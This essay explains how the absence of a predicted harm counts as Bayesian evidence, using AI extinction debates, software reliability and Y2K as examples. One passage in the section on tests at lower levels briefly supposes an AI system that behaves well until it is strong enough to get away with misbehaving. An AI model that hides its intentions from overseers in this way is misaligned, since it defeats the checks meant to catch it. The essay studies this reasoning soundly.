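# What the non-arrival of a predicted AI harm should and should not tell us

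## How a harm that has not come counts as evidence

The non-arrival of a predicted harm means that nobody has observed it by a given date. People have had to decide what to conclude from this after warnings about famine, nuclear war, pandemics and computer failures. They now face the same question about artificial intelligence, because some AI researchers have warned that advanced systems could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, and no such catastrophe has happened. The general question belongs to the theory of evidence, and answering it takes only a little mathematics.

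Some people hold that the AI warnings have already failed. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025); a "doomer" is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe likely. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places AI at the end of a series of panics that all proved wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, think the present calm shows very little, because they consider a chatbot's friendliness poor evidence about what goes on inside it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, quotes and rejects this position. The two sides disagree about how far a period without the predicted harm should change a belief, which anyone can calculate after committing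 to a few numbers.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose somebody warns of a danger and a reader gives it a 30% chance of being real. That 30% is the reader's prior. After seeing that no harm has come, the reader settles on a new figure, the posterior. The difference between the two depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing no harm if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing no harm if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the posterior odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the reader's belief in the danger unchanged, and a ratio near 0 reduces it to almost nothing.

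In symbols, write R for "the danger is real" and N for non-arrival. P(N | R) is then the probability of non-arrival if the danger is real, and the rule becomes:

P(R | N) = P(N | R) × P(R) / [P(N | R) × P(R) + P(N | not R) × P(not R)]

For simplicity, assume that the harm cannot happen if the danger is unreal, so P(N | not R) is 1. Assume also that a real danger of this kind would have struck by now with 90% probability, so P(N | R) is 0.1. With a prior of 30%, the posterior is 0.03 divided by 0.73, or about 4%. Counting cases makes this easier to see. Of 1,000 dangers as credible as this one, 300 are real, and 270 of those have struck by today. That leaves 730 dangers that have not struck, of which only 30 are real.

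If the danger is slow, a real one might have had only a 10% chance of striking by now. In 1,000 cases, 300 of the dangers are real. Of those, 30 have struck and 270 are still to come. That leaves 970 cases without harm so far, and 270 of them are real dangers, so the reader's belief falls only slightly, from 30% to 28%.

Both calculations used the same prior and the same observation. They differed in how likely the harm was to have appeared by now if the danger was real. "Nothing has happened" therefore becomes an argument, about AI or anything else, only when someone estimates that probability.

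The prior also matters, which is why two honest people can see the same decade pass without the harm and still disagree widely about the danger. A reader who began at 99% on the fast danger, the one with a 90% chance of having struck, would still be at 91% after seeing nothing. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that modus tollens, the valid inference from "if H, then O" and "not O" to "not H", becomes invalid when "probably" is added. A hypothesis can still be more likely true than false after we observe something it made very improbable. Sober also argues that evidence is comparative, meaning that an observation favours one hypothesis over another and has no bearing on a hypothesis taken alone unless that hypothesis strictly rules the observation out.

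### Why absence is evidence, and why it is often weak

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, contrary to the familiar slogan. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* uses unicorns as an example, starting from the usual Bayesian definition, on which an observation supports whichever hypothesis made it more likely. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, somebody would probably have met one. The lack of sightings is therefore evidence against their existence.

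The proof takes a line or two, and Econlib reprints Yudkowsky's version of it. If seeing the harm would raise belief in the danger, then not seeing it must lower that belief, because the prior is a weighted mix of the two possible posteriors and has to lie between them. Yudkowsky calls the general law *conservation of expected evidence*, in an essay collected at Read the Sequences. Today's belief is the probability-weighted average of the beliefs one may hold after looking:

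P(R) = P(R | harm seen) × P(harm seen) + P(R | N) × P(N)

With the fast danger, the reader has a 27% chance of seeing the harm and becoming certain the danger is real, and a 73% chance of seeing nothing and dropping to about 4%. The average is 30%, the reader's starting estimate. With the slow danger, the reader has a 3% chance of becoming certain and a 97% chance of dropping to 28%, which also averages 30%. The average stays the same because seeing the harm is less likely than seeing nothing but would change the estimate more.

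The law of conservation of expected evidence rules out counting both an event and its absence as support for the same claim, a mistake common on all sides of such disputes. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a confessor to women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Spee noticed the pattern because he heard many cases, whereas someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one of the two arguments. The same rule applies to people who worry about AI. Someone who counts each report of a deceptive chatbot as support for the danger must count each month without one as evidence against it, however slight.

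How much a failed search tells us depends on how likely it was to find the thing if it was there. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) compares a person who looks for keys on a bookshelf and sees only books with astronomers who looked in vain for Vulcan, a planet thought to be disturbing Mercury's orbit. Both searches support a firm conclusion that the object wasn't there, because keys on a shelf are hard to miss and a planet of the right size ought to have turned up.

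Fossils, the central example in Sober's 2009 paper on absence of evidence, are the opposite kind of case. Biologists who hold that two species share an ancestor expect that intermediate forms once lived. Very few animals leave a fossil, and people have dug up only some of those, so the gaps that critics of evolution point to are likely even if the intermediates existed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that an intermediate form left a fossil that somebody has found. Finding nothing then has a probability of 99% if the species share an ancestor and 100% if there never were any intermediates. The likelihood ratio is 0.99, so the gap does count against shared ancestry, but only very slightly. Finding a single intermediate would settle the matter between those two hypotheses. A search that would probably miss its target can therefore provide strong evidence when it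 succeeds, even though finding nothing is weak evidence.

### When the missing thing is something else

In the AI dispute, much of what people cite as non-arrival is the absence of something other than the catastrophe. For example, *David Sacks is correct* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes a post in which Sacks argues that the doomers expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave every rival behind. Sacks instead saw several companies whose models clustered around similar scores and kept overtaking one another, though he allowed that this could change. A take-off is a precursor, an observable event that a theory predicts will come before the harm. Bayes' rule applies to a missing precursor just as it does to a missing harm, so a theory can be testable years before the harm is due. Sacks's observation counts against theories in which one system races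 ahead alone, but only slightly against a theory in which many evenly matched systems do the damage, because that theory gave no reason to expect a single leader.

In *The death of humanity*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) points out that US unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026, and that Anthropic's own economists found no detectable aggregate rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. He takes this as a signal about AI alarm in general, and says that the people who used to predict mass unemployment now predict extinction. The figures are good evidence against the forecast of mass job losses. They are much weaker evidence against extinction, because they bear on it only to the extent that a world heading for an AI catastrophe would have had heavy job losses by the autumn of 2026. They may also lower trust in the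 forecasters, but only in those who made both predictions.

The list of past panics, as people usually present it, is weaker still. Scott Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten, responds to the argument that people once feared coffee (or overpopulation, or global cooling), that nothing came of it, and that nothing will come of AI either. He replies that people worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol, both of which did enormous harm. An example chosen because it suits the case barely moves a careful reader, who already knew that at least one such example must exist. A fair survey of past warnings, with a count of how many came true, would help to set the prior (the 30% in the example) before anyone asks what to infer from the harm's absence since then. Alexander similarly argues that anyone who appeals to past panics must first show that needless alarms are more common than ignored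 dangers, a task he places somewhere between never done and impossible in principle.

### Wrong, early, prevented or unnoticed

The worked example has so far assumed that people would notice the harm if it came and that nobody did anything to stop it, but either assumption could be wrong. The fast danger in that example has a 90% chance of having struck by now.

Suppose the detection probability, the chance that people would notice the harm if it occurred, is 50%. A real danger can then go unobserved either because it doesn't strike (10%) or because it strikes and nobody notices (half of 90%, or 45%). P(N | R) rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and belief in the danger falls from 30% to 19% instead of to 4%. Sober's 2009 paper also deals with fishing, where the same problem can arise. If a net's mesh is wide, small fish swim through, so an empty net is no reason to think the lake has no small fish.

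Suppose instead that everyone would notice the harm, but that people took precautions that stop it 80% of the time. Then P(N | R) is 10% plus 72%, or 82%, and belief falls only to 26%. The reader has learned very little about whether the danger was real, even though it was a fast one and no harm has occurred.

When both complications apply, 300 of the 1,000 dangers are still real. Of those, 30 have not struck yet, precautions stopped 216, and 54 struck. People noticed 27 of the 54. Removing those known disasters from the count leaves 973 cases in which an observer sees no harm.

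| Explanation of the non-arrival | What is true | Cases out of 1,000 | Share of the quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The danger was never real | 700 | 72% |
| Early | The danger is real and has not struck yet | 30 | 3% |
| Prevented | The danger was real and somebody stopped it | 216 | 22% |
| Unnoticed | The harm came and nobody saw it | 27 | 3% |

These four explanations cover the possibilities, and the share of each depends entirely on the numbers assumed. With no precautions and perfect detection, "wrong" accounts for 96% of the cases in which no harm is seen. With the slow danger, it accounts for 72% and "early" for the other 28%. Real cases can also combine explanations that the table separates, since a forecaster may have exaggerated a danger that people then partly prevented.

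Disappointed forecasters most readily explain that they were early. HumanProgress reports that the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine, still believed at ninety that he had only got the dates wrong. It also quotes Stewart Brand, once a supporter of Ehrlich, asking how many years the world has to go on not ending before one concludes that the reason given for its ending was wrong. The answer depends on the forecast. If a forecaster said beforehand that the danger was slow, its absence so far is almost no evidence against the forecast. But a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance of striking by now, and says afterwards that it was always going to take longer, has switched to a different hypothesis and should still lower their confidence in the original from 30% to 4%. A forecast can also be early because of luck, since a danger with some chance of striking each year can miss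 several years in a row, or because the danger does nothing until some threshold is passed.

The claim that a harm was prevented needs its own evidence. Somebody must have acted, the action must have reached the cause of the harm, and ideally things went worse in a place where nobody acted. Without such evidence, anyone could claim that any absent harm was prevented. Even with it, people can be tempted to make the opposite mistake and judge a danger unreal because preparation kept the damage away (the preparedness paradox). Whether the prediction was wrong or the harm was prevented matters a great deal in practice, because people can save money by dropping precautions against a danger that was never real, but if the precautions stopped the harm, dropping them brings it back.

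"Unnoticed" calls for a look at the search. Who was watching, and would they have recognised the harm?

All three explanations for why the warning could still be right make non-arrival more probable if the danger is real. In the example, with both precautions and poor detection included, the chance of having seen the harm by now was 2.7%. Anyone who relies on those explanations today should therefore have expected a period without visible harm from the start, and it is fair to ask whether they said so at the time.

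### Forecasts, flat predictions and warnings

How much a non-arrival counts against a warning also depends on how the warning was stated. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. This is a flat prediction, with no probability attached, so the absence of war would have refuted it by modus tollens if Morgenthau had set a date more exact than "not for long". John Mueller (2026) quotes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* to show how poorly such predictions hold up. Sceptics make flat predictions too. In the headline of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denies that AI will do so by 2030.

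AI researchers more often forecast with probabilities. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Marcus quotes, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI systems with the wrong goals will have made normal life impossible (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). That forecast implies a chance of about 80% that this will not happen. Mueller complains that such forecasts are "cagey" because the alarmists can announce that they were 90 percent right if humanity is still here in ten years.

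The complaint has something to it, but a year without the disaster still counts slightly against the forecaster. Evidence is comparative, so we should set Shlegeris's 20% against the forecast of a sceptic who says 1%. A quiet year had a probability of 80% on Shlegeris's view and 99% on the sceptic's, a likelihood ratio of 0.81. A reader who gave the two views equal credit beforehand should give Shlegeris's about 45% afterwards. Had the disaster come, the ratio would have been 20 to 1 in Shlegeris's favour. It would take about eleven quiet years, each following a fresh forecast of the same kind, to build up a ratio of ten to one in the sceptic's favour.

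The non-arrival of a harm can't count for much against a prediction that has no date. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without saying when. A quiet year is weak evidence against that estimate, since nobody knows how much of the probability belonged to that year. It also matters which event a date refers to. Pinker quotes the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write, in which AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030. The year in the title was the one its authors considered most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. A 2027 without a catastrophe is therefore what the scenario predicts. A 2027 without superhuman AI would count against their forecast, but by less than the title suggests, because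 the most likely year can easily hold less than half of the probability.

Other predictions specify a condition instead of a date. Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* quotes Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article, in which he argued that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, in anything like present circumstances, is that everyone dies. Years in which nobody builds such an AI do not test this prediction.

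A call for precaution is different again. Yudkowsky and Soares named their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they explain that the title does not express complete certainty. They mean it as one would mean a shout to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. If the friend puts the vial down and lives, nobody accuses the person who shouted of a failed forecast. (The same page does contain a forecast, and a confident one: that AI killing everyone is overwhelmingly the more likely outcome.)

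Whether such a call is sound depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose a danger, if real, will eventually cause a loss of 100, and a precaution would certainly prevent that loss. If the precaution costs 1, it is worth taking whether the probability that the danger is real is 30% or 4%, so even the quiet spell that lowers the probability most in the example gives no reason to drop it. If the precaution costs 20, it is worth taking at 30% or 26%, but not at 19% or 4%.

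## Harms that come late or only past a threshold

Fast and slow dangers differ only in the chance that the danger, if real, would have struck by now. That chance grows with time, but not in the same way for every harm. Some harms are equally likely in any year, while others can't happen until a system is powerful enough. For the second kind, a long period without harm may mean only that nobody has built such a system yet.

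### The mathematics of waiting

Statisticians describe waiting with two functions. Write F(t) for the probability that a real danger has struck by time t. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that it has not. The hazard rate is the chance that the harm arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. Over a year, that is:

h(t) = [F(t + 1) − F(t)] / S(t)

Human lifespans show why the "given that" matters. A newborn has a small chance of dying at age 100, because few people live that long, but someone who has already reached 100 has a large chance of dying at that age.

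Both functions take for granted that the danger is real. To allow for doubt, suppose that it is real with probability p, and that otherwise the harm never comes. This is a mixture model, because it mixes dangers that will strike sooner or later with dangers that never will. Putting 1 − F in place of P(N | R) in Bayes' rule, and simplifying, gives:

P(real | no harm by t) = p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

Multiplying this by the hazard rate gives the chance of harm in the coming year:

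P(harm next year | no harm by t) = p[F(t + 1) − F(t)] / (1 − pF(t))

Software engineers use the same model. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) starts with the probability that a program has no faults, and so never fails, and the probability that a faulty program fails. Each use without a failure then slightly raises the probability that the program has no faults.

How fast the belief falls depends on F. The first example uses the familiar prior of 30% and assumes that a real danger must strike within ten years and is equally likely to do so in any of them. Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 are real and 30 strike each year. After five years 150 have struck, which leaves 850 quiet cases, 150 of them real, so belief in the danger has dropped from 30% to 18%. Another 30 will strike in the sixth year. Although the danger is now less likely to be real, the risk for that year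 is 3.5% (30 out of 850), up from 3.0% (30 out of 1,000) in the first year.

Now suppose that the hazard is constant at 0.1 a year, so that S(t) = e^(−0.1t). A real danger that has not struck by the start of a year then has a 9.5% chance of striking during it, however many years have passed. The chance is slightly below 10% because the rate applies continuously to a shrinking number of cases. After five years, 118 of the 300 real dangers have struck and 182 remain among the 882 quiet cases, so belief that the danger is real has fallen to 21%. About 17 of the remaining real dangers strike in the sixth year, which puts the risk for that year at 2.0%, down from 2.9% in the first.

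| Quiet years so far | Ten-year window: danger is real | Ten-year window: harm next year | Constant hazard: danger is real | Constant hazard: harm next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 18% | 3.5% | 21% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 4% | 4.1% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 1.3% |

In the ten-year window, 30 strikes are still due in each remaining year, and they make up a growing share of the quiet cases as the number of those cases falls. Under a constant hazard, a real danger that has been quiet for five years is no more likely to strike in the next year than a new one, so the only change is that a smaller share of the remaining cases are real.

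More generally, next year's risk is the belief in the danger multiplied by the hazard rate. The belief falls with every quiet year, so the risk can rise only if the hazard rate climbs fast enough to make up for it. Over very short periods, this happens when the hazard rate increases faster than (1 − q)h², where q is the current belief and h is the hazard rate. In the ten-year window the hazard rate is 1/(10 − t), which increases at a rate of h². This is above (1 − q)h², so the risk rises until the end of the window. Anyone who buys protection against such a danger one year at a time has the most reason to buy it in the tenth year, when they have almost stopped believing in the danger.

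### Two probabilities that people confuse

People find this hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 students puzzles with the same structure. In one, a lost letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any drawer. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. Only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right, and none got the numbers right.

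Two thirds of the answers held one of the two probabilities constant. Some students explained that they did not want to commit the gambler's fallacy. They were treating the drawers like independent coin tosses, even though a drawer that was empty a minute ago is still empty. Falk and colleagues suspect that many people treat the 80% as a fixed property of the desk, when it depends on what the searcher knows. They then changed the puzzle to have ten drawers, two of them locked, and a letter that was certainly in one of the ten. Now 18 out of 54 people solved it. (The locked drawers correspond to the 700 unreal dangers in the count of 1,000.) Yet none of the 18 could solve an equivalent puzzle about a late-night bus straight afterwards.

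This confusion leads people to argue when both are right. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might ring between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist thought the dean was less likely to ring at all, but was also more nervous about putting another bottle of flies to sleep, because a call would give them time to wake up and escape. Both reactions were justified. Similarly, if one person says after five quiet years that a danger now looks less real, and another says that next year is riskier than last year was, both can be right under the ten-year window.

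But if the hazard is constant, it is a mistake to call the harm overdue. Falk and colleagues compare this case to a drunk who tries his keys in the dark and forgets which ones he has tried. Each failure makes it less likely that he has the right bunch, and so less likely that his next attempt will succeed.

If a forecaster is certain of the danger (p = 1), the posterior stays at 1 no matter how much time passes without the harm. The forecaster can revise only the expected date.

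### A threshold at an unknown level

A threshold risk does little or no harm until some quantity passes a certain level. The mixture model still applies, with the level in place of time. F(c) becomes the probability that the threshold, if there is one, lies at or below level c.

Suppose the capability of AI systems runs from 0 to 100, and there is a 30% chance that a particular danger is real. If it is, its threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and the harm follows as soon as a system crosses it. If systems have reached 40 without harm, the probability that the danger is real falls to 20%. If they then stay at 40 for a decade, the probability remains at 20%, because nobody has tried a higher level. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a natural resource that collapses if its reserves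 fall too low. The resource's manager learns more about where the tipping point lies only when the reserves reach a new minimum.

The absence of harm at 40 rules out every threshold below 40 but doesn't change the relative likelihood of the higher ones. If a threshold at 50 seemed twice as likely as one at 90 beforehand, it still does. The chance of harm between 40 and 50 has risen from 3.0% to 3.4%, for the same reason that next year's risk rose in the ten-year window. To say anything more about levels above 40, people need a theory of how the harm works.

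Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, sets out a toy model of this kind for AI. The loss is zero while some parameter stays below a critical value, and jumps to a large figure above it. The parameter might be the computing power used in training, or how far a system acts on its own; Perrier leaves the choice open. Every measurement below the critical value is zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. But Perrier assumes the jump, and has no data to show that AI behaves like this. The parameter also fluctuates at random, so a system that is usually below the critical value can cross it by chance. The system's record therefore covers levels up to the highest it has reached, which may be well above its average.

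A threshold can also become an excuse, since a forecaster can always place it just above whatever the latest system can do. In the model, however, belief in the harm falls as capability rises without it. The belief would be down to 8% at level 80 and zero at level 100. A forecaster who then extends the scale to 200 has switched hypotheses, just like one who moves a missed deadline.

### When the harm comes some time after the crossing

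So far we have assumed that the harm follows immediately. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) argue that this is often unrealistic, and that economists have mostly built models at one of two extremes. In one, the catastrophe is bound to happen, and people can only delay it or soften it. In the other, the lack of a catastrophe proves that nobody has crossed the threshold. Liski and Salanié put a random delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe, as may happen with Greenland's melting ice. They compare this to a skater on thinning ice. The first crack, which nobody can see in their model, triggers the disaster, but the skater falls in only when the ice breaks.

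The "legacy of the past" is the chance that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe. It falls while people stay at levels they have tried before and nothing happens, and rises when they try new ones. When harm can be delayed, a pause therefore provides information, because it gives the consequences of earlier steps time to appear.

The history then matters as well as the present level. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares a stock of pollution that rose early and then levelled off with one that rose to the same height only recently. The lack of a disaster so far is good evidence that the first is still below its tipping point, but almost no evidence about the second. Suppose that AI systems jumped from 0 to 40 on the imaginary scale, which gave them a 12% chance of crossing a threshold, and that after a crossing the harm arrives at a constant hazard of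 0.5 a year. If the jump took place five years ago and no harm has followed, the chance that they crossed has fallen to about 1%. If it took place six months ago, the chance is still almost 10%.

The right response to a high legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. If it would, Liski and Salanié find that a planner should cut back sharply, wait for the legacy to shrink, and then expand again, possibly beyond the earlier level. If it would not, a high legacy is a reason to carry on and enjoy the benefits while they last, a policy they call fatalism.

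### Exposure instead of the calendar

Exposure is how much opportunity the harm has had to occur, and years are often a poor measure of it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that an airliner's critical systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure over 30 years is about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft and about 0.01% for a single aircraft.

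They also cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. One machine that runs for ten years has a 0.2% chance of meeting a particular fault of that kind. If 10,000 machines each run for one year, the chance that at least one meets it is 86%.

Calendar time is most misleading when use is growing quickly. Suppose people use a product 1,000 times in its first year, and use doubles every year after that. After ten years, they have used it about a million times, half of them in the tenth year. The ten-year record therefore contains only two years' worth of experience at the current rate of use, and the eleventh year will add as many uses as the first ten combined. Even if the chance of harm per use stayed constant, the hazard measured per year would appear to double annually.

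Which uses count as exposure depends on the harm. If a harm requires an attacker, only attempts by people who could carry it out count. Millions of chatbot conversations provide plenty of exposure to the danger of bad medical advice, but hardly any to a danger that requires an AI system to run computers unsupervised.

### What zero events can show

Doctors can use the rule of three to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication therefore can't rule out a complication rate of 3%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who had never seen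 a particular complication.

The rule estimates how high the true rate r could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for small r gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess of the risk, rather than an upper limit like the rule of three. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, call it the oldest Bayesian account of this sort of induction after Bayes's own. If all n cases so far have turned out the same way, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 operations without a disaster, the estimated chance of a disaster in the next one is 1/102, or about 1%.

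When Laplace's rule is applied to events in time, the answer depends on what one counts as a case. If fifty years pass without an event, the rule puts the chance of one in the next fifty at just under 50% when each year is a case, and at 33% when the whole half-century is a single case. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) correct for this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. After n years without an event, their version puts the chance of one in the next m years at m/(n + m). The formula works for any measure of exposure, so the choice of measure can change the answer greatly. For the product whose use doubles every year, ten years without harm imply a 9% chance of harm in the eleventh if one counts years, and 50% if one counts uses.

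Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss an odd consequence of these formulas. As m grows, m/(n + m) approaches 1, so the event is certain to happen eventually, however long it has stayed away. The mixture model avoids this by giving the possibility that the event never happens its own probability, 1 − p, at the outset, but somebody then has to choose p. Such choices matter when data are scarce. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when nothing has happened yet, and recommends using whatever real information there is.

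A record of zero events can rule out high rates much more easily than it can distinguish between low ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon applied this to the arrival of AI in a 2012 paper, which the online edition of Falk and colleagues quotes. They modelled each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 as a coin toss that decided whether AI would arrive. If the chance of AI was 10% a year, there was only a 0.3% chance of going 56 years without it. If the yearly chance was 1%, this would happen more than half the time, and if it was one in a million, almost always. The record was therefore strong evidence against the 10% rate but did little to separate the other two. Muehlhauser and Salamon offered the model only as a starting point. Its weakness is that it assumes the same chance every year, although researchers in 2012 had far better computers than researchers in 1956.

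### Similar and independent trials

The rule of three and the rule of succession assume that the cases are independent and that the event is equally likely in each. If the surgeon's first 100 patients were young and healthy, their operations show little about the risk to the frail patient who comes next.

Repeated tests are also weaker evidence if they are nearly copies of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. When the assessor is sure that a program has at least some small chance of failing, a very long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence that failures are rare, because the run starts to look like one test repeated many times. The result does not apply to a program simple enough to be free of faults, as a reactor's shutdown system might be, because a long run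 of successes is then also evidence that the program has no faults.

The best-known warning about similar cases is Russell's example of a chicken in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The chicken expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, but he finally wrings its neck. Russell remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped it. After 100 days of food, Laplace's rule would have given the chicken a 99% chance of being fed again, and that figure was highest on the morning the chicken died. If the farmer was waiting for it to reach a certain weight, each meal that seemed to be evidence of safety also brought its death closer. In a milder case, Littlewood and Strigini write that the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

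The usual reply is that induction works well when the mechanism behind the record is stable and people have some idea what it is. Laplace used his rule and 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that the calculation treats every possible rate of sunrise as equally plausible beforehand, although physics gives excellent reasons to expect the next one. The philosopher John Norton generalizes this into a theory that facts about the particular subject, not a universal rule, justify each inductive inference. The chicken needed to know why the farmer was feeding it, and it could not have learned that from more meals.

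Anyone who cites the absence of harm so far, from AI or anything else, as evidence of future safety needs a reason to think that whatever has prevented the harm will keep working. Anyone who still expects the harm needs a reason to think it will stop working. Pointing out that the chicken also felt safe before the farmer killed it isn't enough, because the same could be said of everything that really is safe. The comparison supports a prediction of harm only when it comes with an account of what would cause that harm.

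### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Even a very small chance of catastrophe can be too high, and a record without harm is weakest as evidence about very small chances. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing and an observer who began with no idea of its failure rate. They model this ignorance by treating every rate as equally plausible. The chance that the program will run for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one minus the chance given by Sevilla and Erdil's formula. There is an even chance that it will survive as long again as it already has. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

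Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test raised the figure by four percentage points.

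The good record of the people who built the program does not give the observer a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession to that record as well. If a method of writing software has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it will fail on the eleventh project is still 1 in 12. That is far too high for an airliner, and it assumes that the eleventh project resembles the first ten.

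Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message was still valid. Cheaper computers let people simulate far more hours of operation, but the doubt shifted to whether the simulation and the program that checked its results were correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what people can show, since that depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

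The rule of three applies to catastrophes too. Showing from a clean record alone that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million would take three million similar years without one. A clean record is even weaker evidence about a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. None of this implies that the true chance is high. Someone who believes it is one in a million may well be right, but that estimate must come from an understanding of how the catastrophe would happen.

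### When tests at lower levels do carry over

Engineers often test a structure under more stress than it will ever bear in use and, if it holds, conclude that it is safe under less. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works because the stress is identifiable, such as weight, and the structure responds to it smoothly. Software usually meets neither condition. Its failures tend to come from unusual combinations of inputs, and a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that is almost identical.

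Inferring safety at a higher level from safety at a lower one also requires harm to increase smoothly with the level, with some sign of trouble before the failure. If thin ice always creaks well before it breaks, a skater who hears nothing has good reason to go a little further. Likewise, if a theory predicts that AI systems will cause small accidents of a certain kind before large ones, whether the small ones are happening now is evidence about the risk of large ones. But if a theory predicts that a system will behave well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly, the absence of trouble at lower levels is hardly any evidence against that theory.

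Engineers can also build trust in a product by changing one part at a time and keeping each version in service long enough to collect a convincing record, according to Littlewood and Strigini. They add that this can go wrong even with machinery, because strengthening one part may shift the strain onto another that wasn't designed to bear it.

Developers of self-driving cars face this problem with every new version of their software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with few cars on the road and adds more as they build a record of safe driving. This limits the damage from an early mistake while building up exposure. However, a software update breaks the run of similar trials. The paper cites work that carries the old version's record over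 to the new one, but only on the assumption that the update made the car safer. A more capable AI model is not necessarily safer, because the added ability may be what takes it past a threshold.

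## Y2K: the failures that did not come in January 2000

In the late 1990s, engineers and governments warned that many of the world's computers might fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and when the date came very little went wrong. People have argued ever since about whether Y2K (short for "year 2000") was a false alarm or a disaster that hard work prevented. The lack of failures can't settle the argument, because we would expect it in either case. But some countries and companies prepared much less than others, and comparing how they fared is one way to test whether preparation made the difference.

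### Two missing digits

The fault began when programmers saved money by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became "65". In the early 1960s a byte of memory, enough for one character, cost about a dollar, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Alan Greenspan, who ran the US central bank in the 1990s, had written such programs decades earlier. He said it never occurred to him that anyone would use them for more than a few years (quoted in Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*).

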